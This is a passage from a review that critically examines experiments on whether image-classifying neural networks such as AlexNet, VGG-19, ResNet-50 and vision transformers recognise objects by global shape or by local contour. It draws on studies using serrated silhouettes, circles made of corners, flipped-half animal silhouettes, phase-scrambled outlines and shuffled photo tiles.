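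The reason these networks succeeded is less clear. They may combine contour information over longer distances or use local fragments too large for five pixels of noise to destroy. Jarvers and Neumann doubt that fragment size is the whole explanation, because CORnet-S coped better than VGG-19 despite having fewer layers and filters that span less of the image. They also report that the networks that coped with serrated edges tolerated a disrupted arrangement of parts, so success on serrated edges is not enough to show that they use global shape.

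BagNet-17, whose units each cover only 17 by 17 pixels, did not beat chance even on the plain silhouettes. Jarvers and Neumann suggest that it either can't process shape or handled the unfamiliar style worse than the other networks did. If such small pieces of a silhouette are not enough to identify it, VGG-19 probably uses larger fragments, which again suggests parts rather than very short stretches of edge.

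### The claim of "no access"

Baker and colleagues conclude in their abstract that convolutional networks "have no access to global object shapes", and write in their summary for general readers that the networks have no sensitivity to an object's overall shape. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) repeat the claim about sensitivity in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, but grant that such networks can in theory capture an enormous number of relations within an image.

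The experiment supports two narrower conclusions. VGG-19 can name several objects whose parts are in the wrong places, so it doesn't need the correct arrangement to recognize them. A handful of images is enough to establish this. The correct arrangement is also not enough to keep the right label in VGG-19's top five when the edges are jagged, and the larger set of silhouettes supports this too. People differ from VGG-19 in both respects, although the size of the difference is uncertain.

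These results do not establish that VGG-19 has "no access" to global shape. If the arrangement of parts adds a little to the correct label's score, the network could still name most of the scrambled objects, with less confidence, and still fail when serrated edges raise the scores of a hundred dog breeds. Baker and colleagues raise this latency problem, in which other cues can outweigh information about shape.

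Jarvers and Neumann looked for shape information inside the networks. For each layer, they measured how differently the network responded to every pair of photographs, then checked whether its responses to the corresponding pairs of serrated silhouettes differed in a similar way. The two patterns matched better than chance in AlexNet's second to fourth convolutional layers, but not in its last layers. AlexNet may therefore register some shape information and then discard it, but Jarvers and Neumann caution that other factors could explain the match. For instance, a serrated silhouette has the same size and position as the object in the photograph, and an early layer can respond to those without representing how the parts fit together.

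A stricter test of the claim that networks have "no access" to global shape would train them on classes that differ only in how their local fragments are arranged. If a network still couldn't learn to tell the classes apart, the claim would be much harder to dismiss.

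## Circles built from corners and squares built from curves

In *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020), Baker and colleagues tested whether networks can learn to use global shape. They retrained AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 to tell circles from squares, then tested them on circles built from corners and squares built from curves. A network that relies on local contour should label these circles "square" and these squares "circle".

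### Retraining the last layer or all layers

Transfer learning means retraining a trained network on a new task. Baker and colleagues started with networks trained on ImageNet and replaced the 1,000 outputs with two, "circle" and "square". Restricted transfer learning changes only the weights between the last hidden layer and the outputs. AlexNet has 4,096 units in that layer, so its score for "circle" is a weighted sum of 4,096 features fixed by ImageNet training. Unrestricted transfer learning changes the weights in every layer, so the network can also learn new features.

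In their 2023 article, Baker and colleagues explain that restricted learning tests whether the trained network already has a sensitivity, while unrestricted learning tests whether the network can acquire it. Success with restricted learning shows that the existing features contain enough information for the new task. Failure is harder to interpret because the information could be in an earlier layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't use.

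Unrestricted learning has a different weakness. Training is unlikely to replace the network's ImageNet features if they already solve the task. Training also stopped once the error rate on held-out images had risen six times in a row, and by then AlexNet had gone through its training images only about four times. If the extra freedom makes no difference after such brief training, that is weak evidence about what the architecture could learn.

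The image set contained 16,000 white outlines, ranging in size from little more than a dot to almost the full image. A fifth were held out, and AlexNet mislabelled 1.7% of these after restricted learning and 1.0% after unrestricted learning. VGG-19, with only its last layer retrained and half as many images, mislabelled 2.3%. Although AlexNet had recognized only one of 40 outline drawings in 2018, these low error rates show that its features carry some information about thin outlines, at least for a choice this simple.

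### Eight figures with conflicting cues

Circles and squares differ in overall shape, but also locally, since a circle is curved everywhere and a square has straight lines and corners. A network could learn to tell them apart from either cue. To find out which one the networks had learned, Baker and colleagues drew four circles made of half-squares and four squares made of half-circles. Both kinds came in two overall sizes, with larger or smaller elements.

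| Network | Figures used in retraining | Circles labelled "circle" | Squares labelled "square" | Answers matching overall shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Plain outlines | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| VGG-19 | Plain outlines | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylized images | Plain outlines | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| AlexNet | Lines, squiggles, clouds and stars | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
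| VGG-19 | Lines, squiggles, clouds and stars | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |

After training on plain outlines, AlexNet labelled all four squares "circle" and both large circles "square", with probabilities of at least 96%. Only its answers for the two small circles matched the overall shape. Retraining all layers instead of only the last one changed none of the eight answers, and VGG-19 gave the same answers as AlexNet.

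Baker and colleagues conclude that AlexNet had learned to tell circles from squares entirely by local contour. The results somewhat favor this conclusion, but AlexNet labelled six of the eight figures "circle". A network that defaults to "circle" for unclear figures would mislabel all four squares, which is also what the local contour feature hypothesis predicts. The clearest evidence for it is therefore the two large circles labelled "square". If AlexNet's two "square" labels had fallen on the eight figures at random, both would have gone to circles about one time in five.

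The elements may also be less purely "square" or "circular" than the design requires. Neighbouring half-circles meet at a sharp point, which a plain circle doesn't have. AlexNet may have been unaffected by these points because it relied on straight lines to identify squares. It still classified ordinary squares as squares with high confidence after Baker and colleagues removed their corners.

A clear preference for local contour would not prove that the networks can't use overall shape, because their training never required it. In *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, Jarvers and Neumann (2024) trained small convolutional networks from scratch to tell wide rectangles from tall ones, or an L from a T. The networks were almost perfect when shape was the only cue. When colour or texture also predicted the class, most networks learned the colour or texture instead and did little better than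 chance on shape alone. Some other architectures failed to learn shape even when it was the only cue, so a network that ignores overall shape may be unable to learn it or may never have needed to.

### Training on clouds, squiggles and stars

Baker and colleagues then drew circles and squares out of straight lines, squiggles, clouds or stars, with 1,369 circles and 1,369 squares for each type of element. A network can't distinguish the circles from the squares by a single element, so it has to use something larger. AlexNet labelled 99.95% of the held-out images correctly after restricted learning and 100% after unrestricted learning. VGG-19 also reached 100%.

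On the eight conflicting figures, AlexNet's answers now matched the overall shape six times instead of twice. VGG-19's matches rose from two to four, but it still labelled the large circles "square". A network that always gave the same answer would also get four right. VGG-19 answered "circle" as often for squares as for circles, so its answers no longer favoured the local elements, but they didn't follow the overall shape either.

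AlexNet performed almost identically whether Baker and colleagues had retrained only its last layer or all of them. Retraining only the last layer can't create new features, so ImageNet training must already have given AlexNet features that distinguish a circle of clouds from a square of clouds. The retraining only gave those features more weight. This result rules out the idea that AlexNet detects nothing larger than a very short stretch of edge.

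These features do not necessarily represent global shape. A straight row of clouds occurs only in squares and a bent row only in circles, so one long fragment is enough to identify the class. The two classes therefore differ in their fragments as well as in how those fragments are arranged.

### Coarse filters or global shape

Baker and colleagues believe that AlexNet had switched from small contour fragments to larger ones. They think it gave more weight to coarse filters, which smooth over the elements and respond to the general direction of the outline.

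In an invented example, a circle with a radius of 80 pixels has an outline made of right-angled corners, each 10 pixels wide and 5 pixels high. A filter that spans 8 pixels picks up straight lines and right angles, but the underlying circle bends by only a tenth of a pixel over that distance. A filter that spans 40 pixels covers four corners. If it averages over them, the corners cancel out and leave a band that bends by about 2.5 pixels, which may be enough to distinguish it from the side of a square. But this filter covers only 8% of the circumference and receives no information about the rest.

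If this account is right, cutting a figure into pieces should not matter as long as the pieces are large enough for the coarse filters, and making the elements larger should bring back the local answers. In the invented example, a corner 40 pixels wide would fill the filter, which would register a right angle again.

To test the first prediction, Baker and colleagues took the four figures for which AlexNet's answer had switched to the overall shape and broke them into disconnected fragments. AlexNet gave the same answers as before, with a probability of at least 96% for each. If it had recognized the complete outline of a circle or square, breaking up the outline should have reduced its confidence.

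This is the study's strongest evidence against global shape, but the two-way choice weakens it. A person who had to call curved fragments either "circle" or "square" would probably say "circle" too, even while seeing that the circle was broken. The two probabilities must also add up to 100%, so they can stay the same when the evidence for both answers drops. Baker and colleagues addressed this part of the problem by also comparing the scores before softmax, and they found no reliable difference.

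With only four figures, though, the test could have missed a considerable difference. The reported degrees of freedom suggest that Baker and colleagues treated the intact and fragmented figures as two separate groups of four. Comparing each figure with its own fragmented version would have been more sensitive, because it removes the differences between figures. The result is consistent with a network that ignores how large fragments are arranged, but it can't show that their arrangement has no effect.

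To test the second prediction, they drew one circle with fewer and larger corners. AlexNet labelled it "square" with a probability of 84.6%, although it had labelled the other four circles made of corners "circle". The figure's overall size was well within the range used in training. This supports the coarse-filter account, because a network that represented the circular layout should have been able to use it here too.

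One figure is weak evidence, though, and enlarging the elements also makes the circle less prominent. Kimchi and Palmer (1982), in *Form and Texture in Hierarchically Constructed Patterns*, found that people also see a few relatively large elements as separate parts that stand out. AlexNet was also less certain than usual. Its score for "square" was only about 1.7 higher than its score for "circle", compared with a difference of at least 3.2 for the fragmented figures.

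The account also doesn't explain one of the earlier results. If coarse filters smooth small corners into a curve, they should also smooth small half-circles into a straight line. Yet after training on plain outlines, AlexNet labelled the squares "circle" at every size. A general tendency to label shapes "circle" would explain why smoothing seemed to work for circles but not for squares.

There is also no natural limit to how coarse a filter can be. A 40-pixel filter could cover the entire outline of a small figure and respond to its overall shape, but it would detect only a fragment of a large one. Tests that break figures of many sizes into pieces of many sizes could show how much of the outline AlexNet uses.

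Baker and colleagues also tested AlexNet on a dog made of a few tilted rectangles, which people readily recognize. Using its original 1,000 labels, AlexNet ranked 32 other objects above all 120 of its dog breeds. If the labels were ranked at random, the highest dog breed would typically come about eighth, so AlexNet showed no sign of recognizing the dog. But this was a single picture in a very unfamiliar style.

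### Lines at random angles

In another test, Baker and colleagues placed straight lines along the outline of an invisible circle or square and turned each line to a random angle. The positions of the lines still showed the overall shape, at least in larger figures. They report that AlexNet labelled 59.3% of 2,378 images correctly, slightly better than chance. They also report that it labelled 1,350 of 1,369 circles correctly but only 59 of 1,369 squares.

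The article's own counts imply that AlexNet labelled 1,409 of 2,738 images correctly, an accuracy of 51.5%. The published total of 2,378 probably has two digits swapped. Dividing 1,409 by that total gives 59.3%, which would explain the published accuracy.

Accuracy depends both on how well a network distinguishes circles from squares and on how strongly it favors one answer. The corrected accuracy, though very close to chance, is therefore weaker evidence against global shape than it seems. AlexNet classified 98.6% of the circles and 95.7% of the squares as circles. Of the 78 images it classified as squares, 59 were squares. A split this uneven would almost never occur by chance if the classifications were unrelated to the figures. AlexNet evidently distinguished the two slightly, although its strong bias toward "circle" kept its accuracy close to chance. It may have relied on something other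 than shape, since the circles and squares may also have differed in how densely the lines were spaced.

Baker and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor performance. In the training figures, neighbouring elements of a circle differed in orientation by 12 to 60 degrees, while those of a square differed by 0 or 90 degrees. AlexNet could have learned this relation between neighbours, which the random angles remove. A coarse filter may also have more difficulty smoothing randomly turned lines into a single edge. Both explanations involve fragments larger than one element but smaller than the whole figure.

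### The ResNet-50 that answered "circle"

The third network in the study was a ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained partly on stylized photographs, which have altered textures. Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether this training improves sensitivity to global shape or only to local contour. They retrained all layers on the plain circles and squares, and the network reached 97.5% accuracy on held-out images.

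The network then labelled all eight conflicting figures "circle". Baker and colleagues added five more figures and found that, apart from true squares, only a rectangle and a right triangle got a higher probability for "square" than for "circle". The network labelled both a rhombus and a rectangle with extra corners on its sides "circle". The researchers interpret this as a lack of evidence that the network uses global shape, and they note that even a strong local similarity to squares did not affect its labels.

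The simplest explanation is a response bias. The network may have learned to call a narrow set of features "square" and everything else "circle", which works when every training figure is one or the other. The plain training figures varied in size and position, but Baker and colleagues don't mention rotating them. If all the squares were upright, the network could, for example, have identified them by their long horizontal and vertical lines. It would then call a rhombus with slanted sides a "circle", but could still call an upright rectangle or right triangle a "square".

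This result also doesn't support the local contour feature hypothesis, which predicts "square" for a circle made of corners. In their 2023 article, Baker and colleagues describe the results as "relatively consistent" across AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, but that description doesn't fit ResNet-50. They also didn't run the same test on a ResNet-50 without stylized training, so it is unclear whether the bias came from the architecture or from that training.

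### Responses inside the networks

Baker and colleagues compared AlexNet's responses to four large, centred figures: a plain circle, a plain square, a circle made of corners and a square made of curves. They were looking for signs of overall shape that the network's final outputs might not reveal. In the second layer, the plain circle and the circle made of corners produced the most similar responses. This might reflect their common shape, but the two figures also cover many of the same pixels.

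In a control test, the plain circle and square were small and near the top left of the image. AlexNet's responses to these two were the most alike, as were its responses to the two large test figures, so size and position apparently mattered more than overall shape or local elements. In the original comparison, the most similar pair from the third to the seventh layer was the circle made of corners and the square made of curves, which share neither overall shape nor local elements. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because both contain many sharp points or dense detail. AlexNet may therefore rely on features that don't count as either local contour or global shape.

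In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) tested networks on large shapes made of small ones. They measured how much a network's responses changed when only the large shape changed and when only the small shapes did. For people, the large shape makes the bigger difference. In VGG-16, the large shape mattered slightly more in the early layers, but the small shapes mattered more in the later ones. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets also lacked the human pattern in their last layer.

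An untrained VGG-16 with random weights did show an advantage for global shape. Jacob and colleagues conclude that the architecture has this advantage from the start and that training on object classification removes it. If so, the later preference for local features is not a fixed property of convolutional networks. But changing the large shape also moves the small ones, and the untrained network may be responding to this shift rather than recognizing the shape.

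### People and larger sets of figures

Baker and colleagues collected no human data on these figures, but they state that nobody would call a square made of curves a circle, or a circle made of corners a square. This is very plausible for the original eight figures, but less obvious for the circle with larger corners, the fragmented figures or the smallest figures made of randomly turned lines. Without human answers to the same two-way question, we can't tell which of AlexNet's answers differ from people's.

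Evidence from similar figures suggests that people can use either level but find the overall shape easier. Rezvani, Katanforoush and colleagues (2023), in *Global and Local Visual Processing*, ran two experiments, each with 14 people, using large circles and squares made of 12 small circles or squares. Participants compared either the large shapes or the small ones as quickly as they could, taking an average of 693 milliseconds for the large shapes and 822 for the small ones. In the experiment where they compared each figure with a plain shape, they were no longer reliably faster on the large shapes when the small ones were largest relative to the figure. The circle with larger corners may therefore be harder for people too.

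*Global-Local Processing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rezvani, Shekarizeh and Sabokrou, 2023) reports a much larger test of networks on the same kind of figure. The researchers retrained ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 on 3,000 plain circles and squares, then tested them on 4,152 large shapes made of small ones. ResNet-18's answers matched the small shapes in 85.24% of the images and the large shape in 53.65%. Inception-v3's answers matched the small shapes in 75.6% and the large shape in 62.15%.

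Each pair adds up to more than 100% because some images had the same shape at both levels. If half of them did, ResNet-18 classified about 82% of the conflicting images by their small shapes, and Inception-v3 about 63%. This is far stronger evidence for a local preference than eight figures can provide, and it also shows that the strength of the preference varies between networks. But the small circles are complete circles, a flaw that Baker and colleagues avoided by using half-squares and half-circles. "Circle" is therefore a reasonable answer from a network trained to recognize circles of any size, even when twelve of them form a square.

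Rezvani and colleagues also trained a small network that blurs the image to remove fine detail and then applies two convolutional layers. Its answers matched the large shape in 86.28% of the images and the small shapes in 56.42%. A very simple network that blurs its input can therefore produce mostly "global" answers, much as the coarse-filter account of AlexNet suggests.

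## Animal silhouettes with one half flipped

Scattering an object's parts, as in the six-image test with VGG-19, not only rearranges them but also disconnects them. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) disturbed the arrangement less. They cut animal silhouettes in two along a horizontal line, flipped one half from left to right and rejoined the halves. In a statement from York University, Elder calls the results "Frankensteins" and describes them as objects with the right local features in the wrong places.

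The animals came from nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. Baker and Elder matched ImageNet's labels to these categories, and Doshi and colleagues, who later reused the scheme, list 49 matching labels, from three for the frog to eleven for the lizard. "Tiger" includes eight wild cats, among them the lion and the cheetah, which makes sense because silhouettes hide stripes and spots. The scheme reduces the choice from 1,000 labels to nine categories, excluding labels such as "poodle" and "envelope", so guessing gives 11% accuracy.

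### What the flip changes

Suppose that an animal's body runs from pixel 40 to pixel 100 at the height of the cut. The flip moves each point of the lower half from horizontal position x to 140 − x, so its left edge lands at 100 and its right edge at 40. The halves still meet at both edges, so the figure remains one closed object.

Every bump and notch in the lower half survives as a mirror image. The mirroring should have little effect on how well a network recognizes them, since most ImageNet training, including that of seven of the eight networks Jarvers and Neumann tested, mirrors photographs at random. Accounts differ on which half Baker and Elder flipped (Jarvers and Neumann say the upper, Doshi and colleagues the lower), but the choice doesn't matter because the two resulting figures are mirror images of each other.

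The flip creates new contour fragments only at the two ends of the join. If both sides of the body lean 10 degrees to the right where the cut crosses them, the flip puts a 20-degree bend at each end. If the sides are vertical, or mirror images of each other, there is no bend. A cut that passes through separate legs as well as the body can leave small steps, because the gaps between the legs no longer line up. Even so, the flip does far less damage than cutting out a hammer's claw and pasting it elsewhere.

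The flip also preserves much non-local information. Each horizontal row keeps its number of black pixels, so the figure stays wide where the animal was wide. The ears keep their place relative to the snout if both are in the upper half. Only the left-right relation between the upper and lower halves changes, and a network could be insensitive to this relation while relying heavily on the arrangement within each half.

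### People and networks on the altered figures

Baker and Elder also made fragmented silhouettes, in which they moved the two halves apart without flipping either. They showed all three versions both upright and upside down. Jarvers and Neumann summarize the results as follows:

| Silhouettes compared | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented against whole | Worse | Worse |
| Frankenstein against whole | Worse | Equally good |
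| Upside-down whole against upright whole | Worse | Worse |
| Upside-down Frankenstein against upright Frankenstein | Smaller drop than for whole figures | Same drop as for whole figures |

The fragmented figures serve as a check on the Frankensteins. Moving the halves apart exposes a long straight edge on each, which is a new local feature, and the networks' accuracy fell. Their accuracy on whole silhouettes must therefore have been above chance, so guessing can't explain why it stayed steady on the Frankensteins.

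In Baker and Elder's experiment, the networks performed worse when silhouettes were cut with little rearrangement, but not when they were rearranged with almost no visible cut. The cuts therefore probably also caused much of the drop in VGG-19's confidence in the 2018 experiment, which both cut and rearranged its objects, although those objects were different.

Equal accuracy doesn't rule out a small effect of arrangement, since a network can lose confidence, as the invented hammer network did, and still choose the right animal. The test is also limited because half an animal is a large fragment. An elephant's head and trunk may be enough to identify it, and a network that recognizes elephants from the upper half alone will recognize the Frankenstein too, whether or not it can relate the two halves. Testing each half alone would show how often this happens. If the networks did much better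 on whole animals than on the better of the two halves, they would have to be combining the halves, though perhaps only by adding up the evidence from each.

### Turning the figures upside down

The upside-down figures test whether people have trouble with Frankensteins because the overall shape is disrupted. People are used to seeing animals upright, so turning a silhouette upside down may make the arrangement of its parts harder to use. If people rely partly on that arrangement, inversion should impair their recognition of whole silhouettes more than of Frankensteins, whose arrangement is already wrong. People showed this pattern and the networks did not, which Jarvers and Neumann interpret as a sign of holistic processing in people.

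A smaller drop can also result from lower upright accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that people correctly name 80% of whole animals and 50% of Frankensteins when upright, and that inversion eliminates a quarter of the correct answers that were not lucky guesses. With nine categories, accuracy then falls by 17 percentage points for whole animals and 10 for Frankensteins, even though inversion eliminated the same proportion of those answers for both. The difference between the two drops therefore supports the holistic reading only if it is larger than this proportional loss would produce.

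Recordings of brain activity also support the holistic interpretation. In the conference abstract *The Contribution of Configural Shape to Object Recognition*, Samet, Kahlon and colleagues (2025), including Baker and Elder, report measuring electrical brain activity in 30 people with a method that isolates the difference between the responses to two images. Frankensteins and intact animals produced different responses over the right temporal cortex, and the difference peaked at about 350 milliseconds. It disappeared when the figures were upside down. Inverting a figure changes only the orientation of its local contour, so the difference seems to depend on seeing an animal with its parts in the wrong places.

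In a first experiment with 32 people, Samet and colleagues compared natural silhouettes with artificial shapes that had the same local curvature statistics. People's brains still responded differently to the two between about 150 and 250 milliseconds after the image appeared. Some of this difference remained when the shapes were upside down, unlike the response to Frankensteins. So people may process some aspects of an object's arrangement early and regardless of its orientation, and others later.

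### Stylized training, recurrence and attention

Baker and Elder tested several networks that might be expected to be more sensitive to global shape than an ordinary convolutional network. One was the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on photographs with altered textures.

The second kind was a recurrent network from the CORnet family. Recurrent networks pass their responses through the same layer several times, which lets information spread from one place to its surroundings. Many theories of human vision use this kind of recurrence to explain how the brain groups pieces of contour into one object. The third kind was the vision transformer, which uses attention to combine information from different patches of the image.

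Stylized training, recurrence and attention made no difference. Jarvers and Neumann report that all of these networks did as well on Frankensteins as on whole silhouettes. Stylized training can therefore give a network a much higher shape bias without making it sensitive to how parts are arranged. Recurrence and attention allow distant parts to interact, but the result shows that this is not enough if classifying photographs never requires them to.

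Elder similarly speculates in York University's statement that networks would need training on a broader range of tasks than naming categories to match people's sensitivity to configuration. He also warns about traffic monitoring, where vehicles and pedestrians hide parts of one another and a system has to work out which fragments belong together. His worry is reasonable, but the experiment did not test how networks handle hidden parts, because each Frankenstein is a single object in full view.

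### Predicting individual answers

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still disagree about most of the difficult images. If a flipped cat looks like a rabbit to most people, a good model of human vision should call it a rabbit too. York University reports that none of the networks could accurately predict people's answers trial by trial.

This test is stricter than comparing averages, since a network could match people's average drop in accuracy on Frankensteins while failing on different animals. But people's answers also vary from person to person, and no model can predict that variation, so the networks' results have to be judged against how well one person's answers predict another's.

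Others can repeat the comparison. Baker published the raw data in *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape* (February 2022), with a code for whole, fragmented and Frankenstein figures. According to *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026), Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, has since added tests based on the experiment.

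MindSet is a collection of image sets for testing networks against 30 findings from psychology, and one set uses Baker and Elder's flip. That set extends the method to line drawings and comes with code for generating more figures. Biscione and colleagues summarize the original finding as a large drop in performance for people and little change for networks. This agrees with Jarvers and Neumann's account of the flipped figures, but it would be only half right for the fragmented ones, because both people and networks did worse on them.

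Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks on nine of the 30 sets, but not on the flipped figures. They also ran a related test comparing two ways of moving an object's parts. One changes how the parts relate to each other, and the other changes only their coordinates. People notice the first kind of change more. The networks, which included recent convolutional networks and vision transformers, did not respond to it more strongly, even at the layer with the largest effect in each network. So the lack of sensitivity that Baker and Elder found extends beyond animal silhouettes and the networks of 2022.

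### Symmetric animals and missing detail

Doshi and colleagues raise two objections to the Frankenstein method. The first is that flipping half of a symmetric shape does not change it. A turtle seen from above looks almost the same afterwards, and even for a wolf seen from the side, the flip may only swap the front and hind legs.

Such figures dilute any effect. If half of the silhouettes hardly change and a network's accuracy falls by 10 percentage points on the rest, its average falls by only 5 points, which might go undetected in a modest set of images. The objection weakens the claim that the arrangement of the halves has no effect on networks. It can't explain why people and networks differed, because both saw the same figures and people's average fell anyway.

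Samet and colleagues had already sorted the figures by how much the flip harmed recognition, and they found the late brain response only for those it harmed strongly. This confirms that some Frankensteins are barely harder for people to recognize than the whole figures. It also suggests that the network test would be stronger if it compared whole and flipped versions only for figures that people find hard to recognize when flipped.

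The second objection is that black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration. A silhouette doesn't show the spacing of the eyes or which leg is in front, but a network might use such relations in photographs. Doshi and colleagues therefore built pairs of detailed pictures from the same tiles, so that the arrangement of the tiles determines which animal each picture shows.

The Frankenstein method has an advantage over its successors because it leaves most of the outline continuous, so a failure is hard to blame on strange edges. Networks also succeeded on these figures, so unfamiliarity is not a rival explanation for the main result, as it was with outlines and sawtooth edges. Unfamiliarity could only have hidden a sensitivity to arrangement that the networks show in photographs.

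### The flip applied to 685 photographs

Jarvers and Neumann also applied the flip to their 685 silhouettes. They cut each one at the height of its centre of mass, flipped the lower half and lined up the edges. The objects included vehicles and furniture as well as animals, so the cut must often have passed through separate legs or wheels.

Every network tested except BagNet-17 named the Frankenstein silhouettes correctly more often than chance. The chance rate depends on how often a network gives each answer. A network that called every picture some kind of bird would be right 11.8% of the time, and one that always answered with a fish would never be right, because 81 of the pictures showed birds and none showed fish. Shuffling each network's own answers among the pictures gives a chance rate that accounts for this.

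Jarvers and Neumann conclude that the flip did not affect the better networks. Their statistical test doesn't quite establish that, because it compares accuracy on each kind of silhouette with chance, not with accuracy on the other kinds. A network that fell from 30% on plain silhouettes to 20% on Frankensteins could still score significantly above chance on both. All the networks also did worse on silhouettes than Baker and Elder's did. Jarvers and Neumann attribute this to less carefully chosen images and to stricter scoring, which counted an answer such as "envelope" as wrong.

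AlexNet and VGG-19, which had failed on serrated edges, show the full pattern expected of networks that depend on local contour. The other five networks beat chance on both kinds of altered silhouette.

### Shape in the middle layers

Jarvers and Neumann suspected that a network's final answers might hide what it registers earlier on, and thought this could explain why published studies disagree. Some studies use special images to test what a network can use, while others blend two cues to test which one it prefers. A third group measures which of two images produces responses closer to those for a reference image, and a fourth examines each layer's responses to large sets of images. The last two approaches tend to find more evidence of shape than the first two.

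The review cites Islam and colleagues (2021), who trained a decoder to trace objects from a network's internal responses. The decoder often got an object's outline right but gave different parts of the object different class labels. The network's responses therefore contained enough information to locate the whole object but apparently did not represent it as a single object.

Jarvers and Neumann compared plain, Frankenstein and serrated silhouettes with photographs, layer by layer. In the last layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, plain silhouettes and Frankensteins matched the photographs better than chance, but serrated silhouettes did not. In the later layers of GoogLeNet and the third block of CORnet-S and of both versions of ResNet-50, all three kinds matched, without systematic differences between them. If a layer represented how the halves fit together, flipping one half should have weakened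 the match with the photographs.

Jarvers and Neumann nevertheless credit these deeper networks with a weak selectivity for global shape, because the networks withstand serrated edges. Elsewhere in the article, they say the same networks seem insensitive to global shape, because the networks withstand the flip. The two statements use "global" in different senses. A network needs information on a scale larger than five pixels to withstand five pixels of noise, but it needs the relative position of the object's two halves to detect the flip. A network that recognizes whole paws and heads has the larger-scale information and can do without the relative position of the halves.

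They suggest that the first kind of ability comes from parallel paths. GoogLeNet applies filters of several sizes side by side, and a ResNet adds each block's input to its output, so both can compare what is at one place with what surrounds it. The layers with the most repetitions of this step showed the clearest match. BagNet-17 is as deep as ResNet-50, but most of its filters cover only a single position, and none of its blocks matched for serrated silhouettes. The explanation is plausible, but the networks differ in many other ways, and comparing eight of them can't isolate the cause.

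The evidence that networks later discard shape is mixed. In the last block of ResNet-50, the match fell to chance for plain silhouettes and Frankensteins, and after stylized training it fell to chance for all three kinds. But it returned in the final layer, which receives only the averaged output of the last block, so that block must have kept the information in some form that the comparison of distances did not detect. In the vision transformer, the match disappeared in the final layer, although the network still classified silhouettes better than chance.

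### Slow and fast waves around the outline

Flipping half the silhouette changes its arrangement all at once. Baker, Elder and colleagues took a more gradual approach in the 2024 study of outlines as sums of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its size) and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall along the outline.

A simplified example gives the distance from the centre to the outline in each direction θ as

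r(θ) = 10 + 2 cos 2θ + cos(3θ + φ)

With φ = 0, the outline extends 13 units to the right and 11 to the left. With φ = 90°, it extends 12 units both ways. The amplitudes are the same in both cases, and only the phase of one wave differs. Amplitudes measure how much the outline bulges at each scale. Phases determine how those bulges line up, which is much closer to what arrangement means.

Baker and colleagues either removed the waves above a cutoff frequency, which smooths the outline, or kept their amplitudes and randomized their phases. People did slightly worse with random phases than with the waves removed. ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and SWIN, did significantly better with random phases.

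The networks might have done poorly on the smooth outlines only because these look unlike any real animal. To check, Baker and colleagues made a third set, with random phases and standard amplitudes that carried no information about the animal. The networks also did better on these figures than on the smooth outlines, so part of the gain came from more natural-looking edges. But the two transformers still did worse than with the animal's own amplitudes. They had evidently used those amplitudes to distinguish the animals, even with the bulges in random places.

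The abstract doesn't report the same shortfall for ResNet-50, so a bias against smooth outlines may explain all of the network's improvement. The abstract also gives no accuracies, which makes it hard to judge how much the transformers improved.

Baker and colleagues call this use of amplitudes texture-like. The comparison is apt because a texture also has a characteristic amount of variation at each scale, wherever its individual elements fall. The amplitude of a slow wave, however, depends on the entire outline, so it cannot be determined from a short stretch of contour. The transformers thus seem to use a property of the whole figure that carries little information about how its parts fit together.

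## Photographs cut into tiles and shuffled

Silhouettes and outlines look unlike most training images, so a network may treat them differently from photographs. Tile shuffling instead uses photographs to test how sensitive a network is to arrangement. It divides each photograph into a grid of squares and puts the squares back in random order.

### What a tile keeps

Shuffling the tiles changes only their positions relative to one another. Each tile keeps its contour fragments, its surface and colour, and the arrangement of any part small enough to fit inside it. A 2 by 2 grid has only 24 possible orders, including the original, so about one random shuffle in 24 leaves the photograph unchanged.

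Shuffling also adds false edges. Where two tiles meet that were not neighbours before, contours break off and the brightness can jump along a straight line. A finer grid has more of these seams. The following numbers are for an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size.

| Grid | Side of the largest intact square | Total length of the seams | 33-pixel windows without a seam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 112 pixels | 448 pixels | 69% |
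| 4 by 4 | 56 pixels | 1,344 pixels | 25% |
| 8 by 8 | 28 pixels | 3,136 pixels | 0% |

The last column shows why a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. The BagNet with 33-pixel windows ignores how the windows fit together, but its accuracy could still collapse because a 4 by 4 shuffle puts a seam through three quarters of them, and an 8 by 8 shuffle through all of them.

Accuracy at a single grid size therefore means little. Plotting accuracy across several sizes shows roughly how large the intact pieces must be for a network to classify the object, although smaller pieces also create more seams.

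### Adversarially trained networks in 2019

*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks on shuffled photographs. Adversarial training looks for the tiny change to each training image that harms the network most, then trains the network on the changed image. Zhang and Zhu used ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and Caltech-256, a set of 30,607 photographs in 257 categories. The scores for shuffled images count only photographs that the network named correctly when intact.

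| Network | Intact | 2 by 2 | 4 by 4 | 8 by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 84.8% | 51.5% | 10.8% |
| Underfitting, no adversarial training | 69.0% | 75.6% | 33.4% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial, pixels changed by up to 1/255 | 79.1% | 78.1% | 35.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, pixels changed by up to 8/255 | 66.4% | 58.1% | 20.1% | 7.7% |

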